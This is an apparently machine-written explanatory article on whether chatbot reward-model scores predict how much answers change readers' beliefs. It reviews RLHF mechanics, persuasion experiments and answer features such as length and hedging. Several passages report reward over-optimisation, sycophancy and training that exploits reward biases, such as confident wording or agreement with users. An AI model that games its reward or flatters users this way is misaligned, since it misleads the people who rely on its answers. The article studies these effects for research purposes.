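# Reward models as predictors of how persuasive chatbot answers are

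## What reward scores, approval ratings and belief change each measure

A reward model is software that takes in a question and a chatbot's answer and returns a number, the reward score, which developers treat as a forecast of how much people will like the answer. Most reward models learn from records of which of two answers people preferred, and engineers also call them preference models. The score matters because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT's launch.

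Other researchers, many of them social scientists, study how chatbots affect people's beliefs. They ask people what they think before and after reading a chatbot's answer or having a conversation with it. Both groups score the same kind of text, but their scores can conflict.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their city should charge drivers to enter the centre. Answer A opens with thanks for the question, lists the arguments for and against under headings, and ends by saying that the choice depends on what the reader values. Answer B is a dense paragraph in favour of the charge, with seven figures on traffic, bus speeds and air quality. In this invented example, 73% of readers who see both answers prefer A. Separate groups each read one text and rate their support for a charge from 0 to 100. Average support is 51 after reading A, 58 after reading B, and 50 after reading something unrelated.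 B therefore raises support by 8 points and A by 1, even though most readers prefer A.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants talked to an "immoral" chatbot and to a control version, and rated each on 9-point scales for how much they liked it and how convincing they found it. The study reports lasting changes in moral values, but the ratings did not clearly reflect them, since neither rating differed significantly between the two chatbots. The comparison involved only 53 people, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in liking and does not prove that the two were equally popular.

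The difference between how much people like an answer and how much it changes their beliefs matters in practice. A computer can score an answer in a moment, while measuring belief change takes hundreds or thousands of paid participants, so a score that tracked persuasion would be a cheap way to screen answers for it. Training also raises the score, so if persuasive answers tend to score well, developers who train only for popularity will make chatbots more persuasive without intending to.

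### How people's choices become a score

Lambert notes that developers usually train reward models on comparisons between answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots, collected its early comparisons. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest one, and could mark how strongly they preferred it. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as either-or choices, which left about 118,000 choices about helpfulness. Approval, meaning any favourable judgement of an answer, can take the form of such a choice, a star rating or a mark of "correct".

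To get from choices to numbers, engineers borrow a statistical model of contests, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a hidden positive strength and assumes that A beats B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the two strengths added together. Write each strength as exp(r), where r is the reward score, divide top and bottom by A's strength, and the formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

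The reward model is usually a language model, the kind of program that writes a chatbot's text, with a small extra component that turns its internal state into one number, the score. For each recorded choice, the training procedure uses the formula to calculate the probability of what the person chose, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty. If the chosen and rejected answers have equal scores, the penalty is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 1, the penalty falls to 0.31, and if it trails by 1, the penalty rises to 1.31. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty over all the choices.

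With equal scores, the formula gives 50%. A lead of one point gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. So a well-fitted reward model would score answer A about one point above answer B. Bai and colleagues also convert scores to Elo points, the scale used in chess ratings. One point of reward score equals about 174 Elo points, which also gives 73%.

This calculation doesn't measure what anyone believes. A score gap of 1 is compatible with B raising support for the road charge by 8 points, leaving it unchanged or lowering it by 5. A reward model could still predict belief change if the features people like also happen to change their minds, but that would have to be shown empirically, because the model isn't fitted to predict belief change.

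The formula also uses only the difference between two scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Because training compares answers to the same question, adding a different constant for each question would fit the data just as well. A score of 4 for an answer about road charges and 2 for an answer about vaccines therefore need not mean that people would like the first one more. Any comparison of scores with belief change across many topics has to account for this, and the cleanest comparisons are between answers to the same question.

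A single number also doesn't show how much readers disagree. The 73% could mean that every reader leans mildly towards A, or that 73 of every 100 readers firmly prefer A and the other 27 firmly prefer B. Bai and colleagues found that their own staff agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Approval is also a poor guide to truth unless the judge checks the answer's claims. The preferred answer in a pair only has to be better than the other one, and Lambert notes that both can be wrong. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but its researchers did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work, even though checking a link takes one click, less time than checking a figure about bus speeds.

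### Two uses of the score

The simpler use, best-of-n selection, leaves the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot generates n candidate answers to a question, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues mostly used n = 16 when they collected data this way. If a chatbot produced answers like A and answers like B equally often, and every A outscored every B, a user would see a B only when all 16 candidates were Bs, about once in 65,000 questions. But selection can only choose among the answers the chatbot generates, so an answer it writes once in a thousand attempts can appear to users at most about 1.6% of the time with n = 16, however high its score.

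RLHF changes the chatbot itself. The training procedure looks for the chatbot π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a question, y is an answer that π writes to it, and E[r(x, y)] is the average score of those answers. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, π_ref. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each answer it takes the logarithm of how much more likely the new chatbot is to write it than the old one was, and averages over the new chatbot's answers. It is zero when the two behave identically, and β sets how much drift costs.

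For a given question, the chatbot that maximises this objective, including the penalty, gives each answer with a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). Take A and B again, equally likely at the start and one point apart. With β = 1, the trained chatbot picks A over B 73% of the time, exactly as often as readers do. With β = 0.1, the odds in favour of A are about 22,000 to 1, so the chatbot almost never picks B, even though more than a quarter of readers prefer it. Since B was the persuasive answer, training for approval would make the chatbot less persuasive here. It would have made the chatbot more persuasive if readers had preferred B.

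Real training runs do not reach this optimum. Bai and colleagues set the weight of the penalty at 0.001 and thought the penalty might be completely unnecessary. They also admitted there was "no good reason" to use the raw score as the reward, except that it was simple and earlier work had done so. Because the score only approximates human judgement, training hard to maximise it can raise the score without raising approval, which engineers call over-optimisation.

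The score does not have to represent approval for either use. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict belief change and used it for the same kind of selection.

### How researchers measure belief change

Belief change is the shift in a reader's stated belief or attitude that an answer causes. Measuring it is laborious because a study has to show that the answer caused the shift. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the full procedure. UK participants first rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a conversation with a persuader (a human or an AI) or to a control conversation with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. Persuasive conversations typically lasted about 14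 minutes. Afterward, everyone rated the same stance again.

An answer's effect is the treated group's average final rating minus the control group's. In the road-charge example, readers of B finish at an average of 58 and the control group at 50, so B's effect is 8 percentage points (pp), where one pp is one point on the 0 to 100 scale. A's effect is 1 pp. An answer's persuasiveness is its effect in the direction it argues for.

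The change in support among B's readers can overstate or understate B's effect, because support can also change among people who haven't read B. If both groups had started at 47, B's readers would have risen 11 percentage points to 58, but the controls would also have risen 3 points to 50. If both had started at 53, B's readers would have risen only 5 points, while the controls would have fallen 3. In both cases, comparing B's readers with the controls gives an effect of 8 points.

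Ratings can change for reasons unrelated to what people read. People think a little harder about a question the second time they see it. If the researcher recruits only people with extreme opinions, some of the extreme first ratings will be flukes, so the second ratings will be milder on average whatever people read in between. When the second rating comes weeks later, events in the news may also have changed people's opinions. A control group shows how much ratings change for all these reasons, provided that the researcher assigns people to it at random. If people could choose what to read, those who chose B might well be the ones who already favoured a road charge.

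A neutral chat makes a better control than no chat, because both groups then spend time talking to a machine and both get tired. But someone who has just spent 15 minutes with a chatbot that argued for road charges can guess what the researchers hope to see and may give a higher rating to please them, while the control group has no such hint.

With random assignment, the first rating is optional because the groups start out equal on average, but it makes the results more precise. People's views on road charges differ by far more than one answer will move them, which makes small effects hard to detect. If first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 64% of the variance in the second, so an experiment needs only about a third as many participants. Political scientists long hesitated to ask twice for fear that the repetition would alter the results. Clifford, Sheagley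 and Piston (2021) tested this in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, and the study's preprint, *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, reports a substantial gain in precision with little or no bias. The evidence is reassuring but not conclusive, because it came from six experiments on convenience samples.

An average effect also doesn't show how much any particular reader moved. An effect of 8 percentage points could mean that everyone moved by 8 points, or that one reader in ten moved by 80 and the rest did not move. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants did not change their belief in 22.1% of cases, whatever the AI suggested. Some researchers therefore also count how many people switch sides. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48% of people who initially opposed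 a stance supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

### Facts, attitudes, confidence and actions

A 0 to 100 scale can measure different things, such as belief in a factual claim or support for a policy. A reader's belief that buses run faster in cities that charge drivers can be right or wrong. Support for a charge is an attitude with no correct answer, and two people may agree on every fact about buses and still disagree about the charge.

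Confidence in a belief is another separate measure. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) used one slider for how much participants believed a statement and another for how sure they were of that belief, both before and after a conversation. Someone might stay at 70 on the first slider and go from 40 to 90 on the second. A study with only the first slider would record no effect, although this person would now be much harder to argue with. The same questionnaire asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether their conversational partner "was persuasive". That item measures perceived persuasiveness, which is closer to approval than to belief change because it is an opinion about the partner.

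Belief change measures how far and in which direction a reader's view moves, but not whether the resulting belief is accurate. A reader who moves 10 points towards a false claim counts the same as one who moves 10 points towards a true one. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) shows one way to measure accuracy as well. Participants answered a quiz before and after using a chatbot, and the researchers gave each belief a score that was negative for confidence in something wrong, zero for neutrality and positive for confidence in something right. Moving from a confident error to neutrality therefore counted as an improvement. A chatbot with little sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, turned more wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones than a highly sycophantic version did.

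Persuasion can also be measured by what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge UK adults to sign real petitions, and counted only those who completed the form on a separate website with their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The researchers also measured support for the petitions, and found no sign that the versions of the AI that shifted support most also got the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first study and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Supplying information about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures.

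These correlations are uncertain because they rest on few data points. With 15, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight the range is even wider. The eight strategies also produced fairly similar signing rates, which left little variation for another measure to correlate with. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did, so changing people's minds and getting supporters to act seem to be different tasks. One persuader can still do better at both when the differences between persuaders are larger. In the comparison with human persuaders, the AI beat professional canvassers at changing attitudes and was also more than three times as effective at raising real money for charity.

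The communication scholars Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that treating persuasion as a short-term shift on a survey is too narrow. They define it as a process that unfolds over time and includes behaviour, lasting revision of beliefs and changes in where people look for information. They grant that randomised experiments are good at isolating causes, but argue that because a chatbot adapts to each person, every participant gets a different conversation and the experimenter does not control the treatment being tested. They add that one user may see the chatbot as an expert while another sees it as a gullible machine or a corporate script, and that most studies do not measure this difference.

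The point about control is weaker than it looks. Random assignment still lets researchers measure the average effect of giving people this chatbot with these instructions, just as a trial can show that psychotherapy works although no two sessions are alike. It does not show which part of the conversation caused the effect, and the critics are right that transcripts and interviews would help with that. The point about time is stronger, because most of an immediate shift in belief may fade. In the 2025 study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. More than half of the effect had faded, but too much remained to dismiss it as a passing mood. An immediate rating is therefore a reasonable way to compare two answers to the same question, but a poor estimate of how either will have affected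 its readers a year later.

The table sets out where each of the four numbers comes from.

| Quantity | Who supplies it | When | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | A reward model | As soon as an answer exists | Whether any reader's belief moves, and whether the answer is true |
| Approval | A person who compares, rates or marks answers | Just after reading | What that person believed before and believes now, and any error they did not check |
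| Belief change | Readers and a control group, through their ratings | Before and after reading, sometimes again weeks later | Whether readers liked the answer, whether their new belief is true, and what they go on to do |
| Accuracy of the resulting belief | A researcher with an answer key, who marks the readers' beliefs | After the final rating | Attitudes and other matters without an answer key |

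## Whether messages rated persuasive are the ones that persuade

Designers of health and political campaigns usually have more draft messages than they can run, and testing each one in an experiment is slow and expensive. Many of them instead ask a sample of people how convincing each draft is and pick the one with the highest average rating. They use perceived persuasiveness as a proxy for actual persuasiveness, much as a developer would if they screened chatbot answers by reward score. Communication researchers have argued since at least 2007 about whether this works, and much of the argument is about the difference between comparing people and comparing messages.

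### The correlation across people

In *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) combined 40 estimates from earlier research. They found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people judged a message to be and their attitude towards what it recommended, and concluded that these judgements are valuable for testing drafts.

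The 0.41 correlation between ratings and attitudes includes a correction for measurement error. Noisy questionnaires make a correlation look weaker than it is, so researchers divide the observed value by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. If both scales had a reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.33 would become 0.41. Even with this correction, ratings account for only about 17% of the variation in attitudes (0.41 squared). A favourable attitude after a message also doesn't show that the message changed anyone's beliefs. Someone who already wanted to quit smoking will have a favourable attitude to quitting after an anti-smoking advertisement, whether or not the advertisement had any effect.

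A correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Thinking that a message is effective might help it persuade, or people might change their minds first and then call the message effective. Dillard, Shen and Vail (2007), in *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, compared these explanations in five studies, and the results favored the first in all five. But the evidence is weaker than five consistent results suggest. Two of the studies were surveys of about 200 people at a single moment, and the researchers compared how well each explanation fitted the same set of correlations. They call only the last study, with 119 people and two public service announcements, an experiment. A causal model can fit well and still leave out a third factor, such as how ready someone already was to follow the message's advice. The meta-analysis from the same year, which shares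 two authors with this paper, still lists the causal relationship as an open question.

Dillard, Shen and Vail argue that ratings would be meaningless for testing drafts if persuasion caused the ratings. That seems too strong. If people rated a message highly because it had changed their minds, a high rating would be a good sign that the message had worked. The direction of causation matters more when someone tries to raise the rating, as RLHF does with a reward score. If high ratings are an effect of persuasion and not a cause of it, a chatbot that learns to earn them in some other way won't necessarily become more persuasive.

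### Choosing between two messages

In 2018 the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe checked how well persuasiveness ratings could help a campaign designer choose between two drafts. He gathered 151 pairs of competing messages from 35 studies with data on both perceived and actual persuasiveness. In 58% of the pairs, the message with the higher rating also persuaded more, a result not statistically distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. The average correlation between how messages ranked on ratings and how they ranked on actual effects was −0.05, which is effectively zero.

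The 58% probably understates how accurate the ratings were, because experiments are also sometimes wrong about which message is more persuasive. Suppose two messages about a road charge differ by 2 percentage points in their true effects, people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, and 200 people read each message. The less persuasive message would come out ahead by chance in about 21% of such experiments. A judge who always picked the more persuasive message would therefore appear right only 79% of the time, and ratings that were right 64% of the time would appear right 58% of the time.

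Those numbers are invented, but small differences between messages are normal. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) cites earlier reviews in which the typical effect of a design choice was a correlation of 0.11 or 0.18. Squaring those correlations shows that the version people read explains only 1% to 3% of the variation in how they respond, which leaves very little for ratings to detect.

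Ratings can correlate at 0.41 with attitudes and still do little better than chance at choosing messages. In a small hypothetical example, six people each read one of two messages and rate it from 1 to 5, and the researchers know how far the message moved each reader.

| | First reader | Second reader | Third reader | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A, rating | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Message A, belief change (pp) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
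| Message B, rating | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Message B, belief change (pp) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Across all six readers, the correlation between rating and belief change is 0.45, slightly higher than in the meta-analysis. But a designer choosing the higher-rated message would pick A, even though B changed its readers' beliefs twice as much.

Each reader's difference from the average rating (3.5) is multiplied by their difference from the average belief change (3), and the six products add up to 5. Dividing by 11, which reflects how widely the ratings and belief changes are spread, gives the correlation, 0.45. It is positive because differences between readers of the same message contribute +8 to the total of 5, while the difference between the two messages contributes −3. In real data, the choice of message explains so little of the variation that the differences between readers would usually outweigh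 it by far more, and even a completely backwards ranking of the messages would barely affect the overall correlation.

O'Keefe (2024), in *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses*, calls this mistake the atomistic fallacy: drawing a conclusion about groups from a correlation among their members. Here each message's readers form a group. He finds the mistake throughout communication research. In one of his examples, a 2024 study of political messages that generative AI helped tailor to people's personalities, Simchon and colleagues cited the correlation across people to justify using ratings. He also cites a case in which the two kinds of evidence gave different results. In a 2022 paper on charity appeals, people who felt more shame were more willing to donate, but a comparison of the appeals themselves found no association between arousing shame and willingness to donate.

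O'Keefe accepts that ratings might still rank messages correctly, but argues that a correlation across people can't show that they do. He goes slightly too far in treating that correlation as irrelevant. If ratings were unrelated to belief change even among readers of the same message, there would be less reason to expect them to show which messages persuade more. But the correlation is weak evidence, and direct comparisons of messages count for much more.

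O'Keefe also suggests that a rating may largely reflect how ready the reader already was to change, which would explain why ratings track differences between people better than differences between messages. For example, a smoker who has set a date to quit might find an advertisement convincing and later quit, while a committed smoker might find it stupid and keep smoking. Their ratings would predict who quits even if the advertisement affected neither of them. In several studies that O'Keefe cites, smokers who planned to quit or had tried before rated anti-smoking messages more highly than other smokers did, and nonsmokers rated them more highly than smokers did.

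*Effects of Vaping Prevention Messages on Electronic Vapor Product Beliefs* reports a trial that fits O'Keefe's explanation. The trial randomly assigned 569 young adults in Vermont to see eight messages about vaping or eight about sun safety. The vaping group responded well to its messages, but the trial found no effect on beliefs about vaping, perceived harm or behaviour. Yet a month later, people in the vaping group who had given higher ratings were less likely to intend to try cigarettes. This analysis was exploratory and concerned a single outcome, so it illustrates the explanation without proving it.

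### The case for ratings

Defenders of ratings argue that what researchers ask matters a lot. Baig and colleagues (2021) distinguish message perceptions, which are judgements of the message ("This message is convincing"), from effects perceptions, which are people's reports of what the message does to them ("This ad makes me want to quit smoking"). They treat the two as related but distinct. Older questionnaires often didn't clearly separate the two. *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a study of 155 students and 100 other adults, found that people's judgements combined an overall verdict on a message's impact with opinions about its particular qualities.

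The best evidence for the defence comes from *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness* (Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with 1,514 US adolescents. Participants watched either advertisements from The Real Cost, a US government campaign against vaping, or control videos. They watched three videos at each of three visits over three weeks, and answered questions about how open they were to vaping. At a fourth visit, the group that had seen the advertisements was less open to vaping than the control group. It had also rated its videos higher at the first visit, and those early ratings predicted openness to vaping at all four visits.

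Ma and colleagues then estimated how much of the advertisements' effect each kind of rating explained. Effects perceptions statistically accounted for all of it, with an estimated path of −0.30, compared with −0.04 for message perceptions. The researchers conclude that ratings, especially effects perceptions, may help designers select messages with more potential to change behaviour.

The trial shows that the advertisements worked. *Impact of Vaping Prevention Advertisements on US Adolescents*, which appears to describe the same trial, reports that they also made attitudes to smoking less positive. The trial is more limited as evidence about ratings. The professional campaign did better than the control videos on both ratings and outcomes, which is encouraging, but choosing between two professional advertisements is harder. The researchers also assigned the videos at random, but not the ratings.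 Adolescents who were never going to vape may have said that the advertisements put them off vaping, and such answers would predict their openness to vaping at every visit, including the first. The distinction between the two kinds of rating still deserves attention, because a question about one's own reaction is at least about the relevant thing.

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested whether experienced judges could predict the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 political issues. The practitioners worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). They did barely better than chance and no better than members of the public. Because they were predicting other people's reactions,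 the result doesn't rule out a good question about one's own reaction. It does count heavily against asking anyone, expert or not, which message would change somebody else's mind.

Designers who can't wait to see who quits smoking can measure messages' effects on attitudes in a small experiment, which is a better shortcut than surveying opinions about the messages. O'Keefe's review *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) covered 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, and found that messages' relative effects were very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Shifts in attitude did not clearly predict signatures in the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, which is a reason not to rely too much on attitudes, but O'Keefe's review draws on much broader evidence.

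In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 US political campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people, about 800 per advertisement.

### Crowdworkers compare human and AI replies

Perceived persuasiveness can also be measured by having people compare arguments instead of rating them on a scale. For *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (2022), researchers showed people pairs of arguments and asked which was more persuasive. They used 336 arguments, covering 14 rhetorical techniques on both sides of 12 UK policy issues, so that no technique's result would depend on the quirks of one text. The resulting data have the same form as the choices used to train a reward model, but they are still opinions about persuasion, not measurements of whether anyone was persuaded.

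Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, used the same format to compare people with a chatbot. They took 100 posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. A user whose view changes awards a "delta" to the person who changed it. Each post came with a human reply from someone who had earned a delta, and the researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, write a competing reply. For each pair, three crowdworkers chose the reply they thought more likely to change the poster's view.

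A majority of the crowdworkers chose the GPT-3.5 reply in 83 of the 100 cases. The crowdworkers largely agreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The crowdworkers' own opinions seem to have influenced some of these choices. They also said whether they agreed with each reply, and in 42 cases the majority agreed with only one of the two. In 37 of those, the majority chose that reply as more persuasive. But agreement can't explain all the choices, because in the other 58 cases, where the majority agreed with both replies or with neither, they still chose GPT-3.5 49 times.

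Dönmez and Falenska also used automatic classifiers to label the social functions of each text, such as sharing knowledge, pointing to common ground or expressing trust in the other person. On the forum, replies that earned deltas were more likely than other replies to share knowledge or point to common ground. The AI replies did both less often than those successful human replies, and nearly always expressed trust, with phrases like the one in the paper's title. The crowdworkers favoured GPT-3.5 by a similar margin whatever mix of trust and knowledge the two replies contained.

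The study can't show whether the crowdworkers were wrong, because nobody who wrote a post ever read a GPT-3.5 reply. The human replies had a record of success, but the GPT-3.5 replies might have earned more deltas. Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge that the crowdworkers, who often did not hold the opinion in question, could only guess what would change someone else's mind. Broockman and colleagues found that people are poor at guessing this. The high agreement among the crowdworkers doesn't show that they were right, because people can share a mistaken idea of what persuades.

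The comparison was also somewhat unequal. When a user earned a delta after several comments, the researchers counted all of that user's earlier comments in the exchange as successful. Some human replies may therefore have been fragments of a longer discussion, while GPT-3.5 wrote each reply as a single attempt to win the argument. Length may also have mattered, because the researchers capped the length of the AI's replies while human replies varied widely. They sampled texts of different lengths to reduce this problem.

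The sample was small, and the researchers describe the exercise as exploratory. GPT-3.5-turbo was already old when they generated its replies in December 2024. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in controlled experiments that newer models changed people's attitudes more than expert human persuaders did, so the crowdworkers may well have been right that AI is generally more persuasive than people. That would not mean they could tell which of two AI replies is more persuasive, which is the kind of comparison a reward model is meant to make.

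### From convincing answers to preferred answers

A reward model trained on choices like these would learn to predict perceived persuasiveness. Some people rate every message generously and others harshly, but these habits cancel out when the same person chooses between two texts instead of rating each on a scale. A smoker's general readiness to quit would therefore affect the choices less. Bias would remain when two answers take opposite sides, because a supporter of road charges will tend to find the answer in favour of them more convincing.

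Removing the generous and harsh judges still would not make the ranking correct, because O'Keefe's 58% already came from comparing messages, not individual readers. To test whether such a reward model ranks answers by persuasiveness, researchers would have to measure belief change for several answers to the same question, repeat this for many questions, and count how often the higher-scoring answer had the larger effect. Showing that readers who like an answer also tend to change their beliefs more would not be enough.

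Predicting persuasion from ratings is especially hard in best-of-n selection. Sixteen answers from one chatbot to one question probably resemble each other much more than an anti-vaping advertisement resembles a control video, so the success of ratings in the trial by Ma and colleagues is weak evidence that they would work here. Ratings seem more likely to separate an effective message from an irrelevant one than to find the best of several similar drafts.

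Ordinary preference data are even less directly related to belief change, because they record which answer people think is better, not which is more convincing. A reader of the two road-charge answers might find B more convincing and still prefer A because they wanted help thinking the question through. Many chatbot answers, such as a recipe or a corrected paragraph, don't argue for anything, so preferences between them have little to do with persuasion. Neither the 58% nor the 83% therefore estimates how well an ordinary reward score predicts belief change. Such a score could predict it less well than a rating of persuasiveness does, because it measures something else, or better, because someone who picks the more useful answer doesn't have to guess what would change a stranger's mind.

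The missing correlation between approval and actual persuasiveness also cannot be calculated from the correlation of each with perceived persuasiveness. If both of those correlations were 0.6 across answers, the missing one could still lie anywhere from −0.28 to 1. If approval still correlated at 0.6 with perceived persuasiveness, but perceived and actual persuasiveness had zero correlation, close to what O'Keefe found for campaign messages, the range would be −0.8 to 0.8.

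## Which features of an answer raise its rating and which move beliefs

Whether reward scores can predict persuasion depends on whether the features people like in an answer also change their minds. In the road-charge example, those features might be answer A's headings or answer B's seven figures. Researchers have mostly studied approval and belief change separately, with different people and different kinds of question, so comparing the results takes care.

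In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, to study which features of an answer people reward. In each PRISM conversation, up to four language models answered the same opening question, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The researchers measured twelve features, such as length and use of refusal phrases, in 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 participants. They then compared answers to the same question to estimate how the rating changed with each feature when the other features, the model and the display position stayed the same.

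Because the comparisons stay within one conversation, differences between generous and harsh raters can't distort them. But nobody varied the features deliberately, so people may have rated a longer answer higher for some other merit that the twelve features don't measure. The features also leave most of people's taste unexplained. The best and worst answers to a question were typically 52 points apart, and the twelve features together explained only about 6% of the variation in ratings beyond what the model and display position explained.

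### Length

Length had the strongest relationship with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on average, compared with 3.69 points for an answer one standard deviation closer in meaning to the question. Later in the conversations, participants compared pairs of answers from the same model, and the longer one still tended to get a higher rating, though the estimate fell to 1.84 points. Half of the opening answers had 57 words or fewer, so these results don't show that people would prefer 600 words to 300.

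The extra rating for length was 1.68 points larger in conversations about controversial topics, where persuasion matters most. It was smaller among participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations. Requests for shorter answers seem to be less common than requests for longer ones. The researchers detected at least one request for a shorter answer from 7% of participants and at least one for a longer answer from 24%, although their software missed most requests of both kinds.

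Reward models can learn to favour longer answers from the people whose choices train them. Chen and colleagues cite work by Singhal and colleagues as evidence that preference models have this bias. Developers have since tried to remove it, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a correct solution (171 words on average), a wrong one (184) and a padded version of the correct one (477). A reward model that scores only correctness should score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded.

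None of the five models passed this test. The oldest did no better than chance when the correct and wrong solutions were of similar length, but it usually scored the correct one higher when it was padded, so it was mostly rewarding length. The developers of several newer models had selected training data to eliminate the preference for long answers, and those models sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

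The bias looks smaller in a setting closer to best-of-n selection. When Fein and colleagues generated 64 answers to each of several hundred general questions, the correlation between length and reward score among answers to the same question averaged only 0.10 in absolute value. If scores and lengths roughly follow a bell curve, picking the top answer out of 64 would change the answer's length by about a quarter of a standard deviation. RLHF could exploit the bias further, because it isn't limited to those 64 answers.

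Length also affects what readers believe, or at least how much they trust an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people an AI's answers to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with no explanation beyond a nine-word statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones.

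Long explanations didn't help participants tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one of each, participants had more confidence in the correct answer about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Trusting the AI's answer was probably close to believing it, because few participants knew much about the exam topics, and when they had to choose an answer themselves, they picked the AI's 82% of the time. But the researchers did not ask what participants thought before they saw the AI's answer, so the results don't quite show belief change.

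Human ratings and readers' confidence both rise with the length of an answer, but newer reward models sometimes penalise length. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues can't show whether padding alone would raise readers' confidence, because longer explanations usually also contain more reasons.

### Confident and hedged wording

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a reward model's bias towards longer answers may cause training to push a chatbot towards other high-scoring features, most likely confident wording or agreement with the user.

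Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Hosking and colleagues in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. Newer tests show a similar problem in reward models. Fein and colleagues took answers of the form "The answer is X" and hedged them to read "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X." If X is wrong, the hedged version is better because it warns the reader, but all five reward models scored the direct version higher. When the researchers hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

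The researchers reduced this bias against hedged answers without retraining the models. They averaged a reward model's internal state over many hedged answers, subtracted the average over the same answers without hedges, and treated the difference as the direction in which the model represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the internal state before the model calculated its score. After the correction, every model preferred direct wording on questions it had judged correctly and hedged wording on questions it had got wrong. The correction barely affected performance on a standard test of reward models.

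People may tolerate caution more than reward models do. In PRISM, phrases of caution had almost no relationship with ratings (0.05 points), while refusals and disclaimers about being an AI lowered them by 2.14 points. The comparison is loose because a warning that a medicine can be dangerous counts as caution but expresses no doubt about the answer.

The experiment in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* provides the most direct evidence on what moves beliefs. The 304 participants judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, read an AI's answer to each, and judged them again. The scale had no midpoint, so everyone had to take a side. The researchers made the wording of the AI's answers hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly"), and separately varied the amount of detail. They recorded how many points participants moved towards the AI's position (a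 shift) and whether they moved from one side of the scale to the other (a switch).

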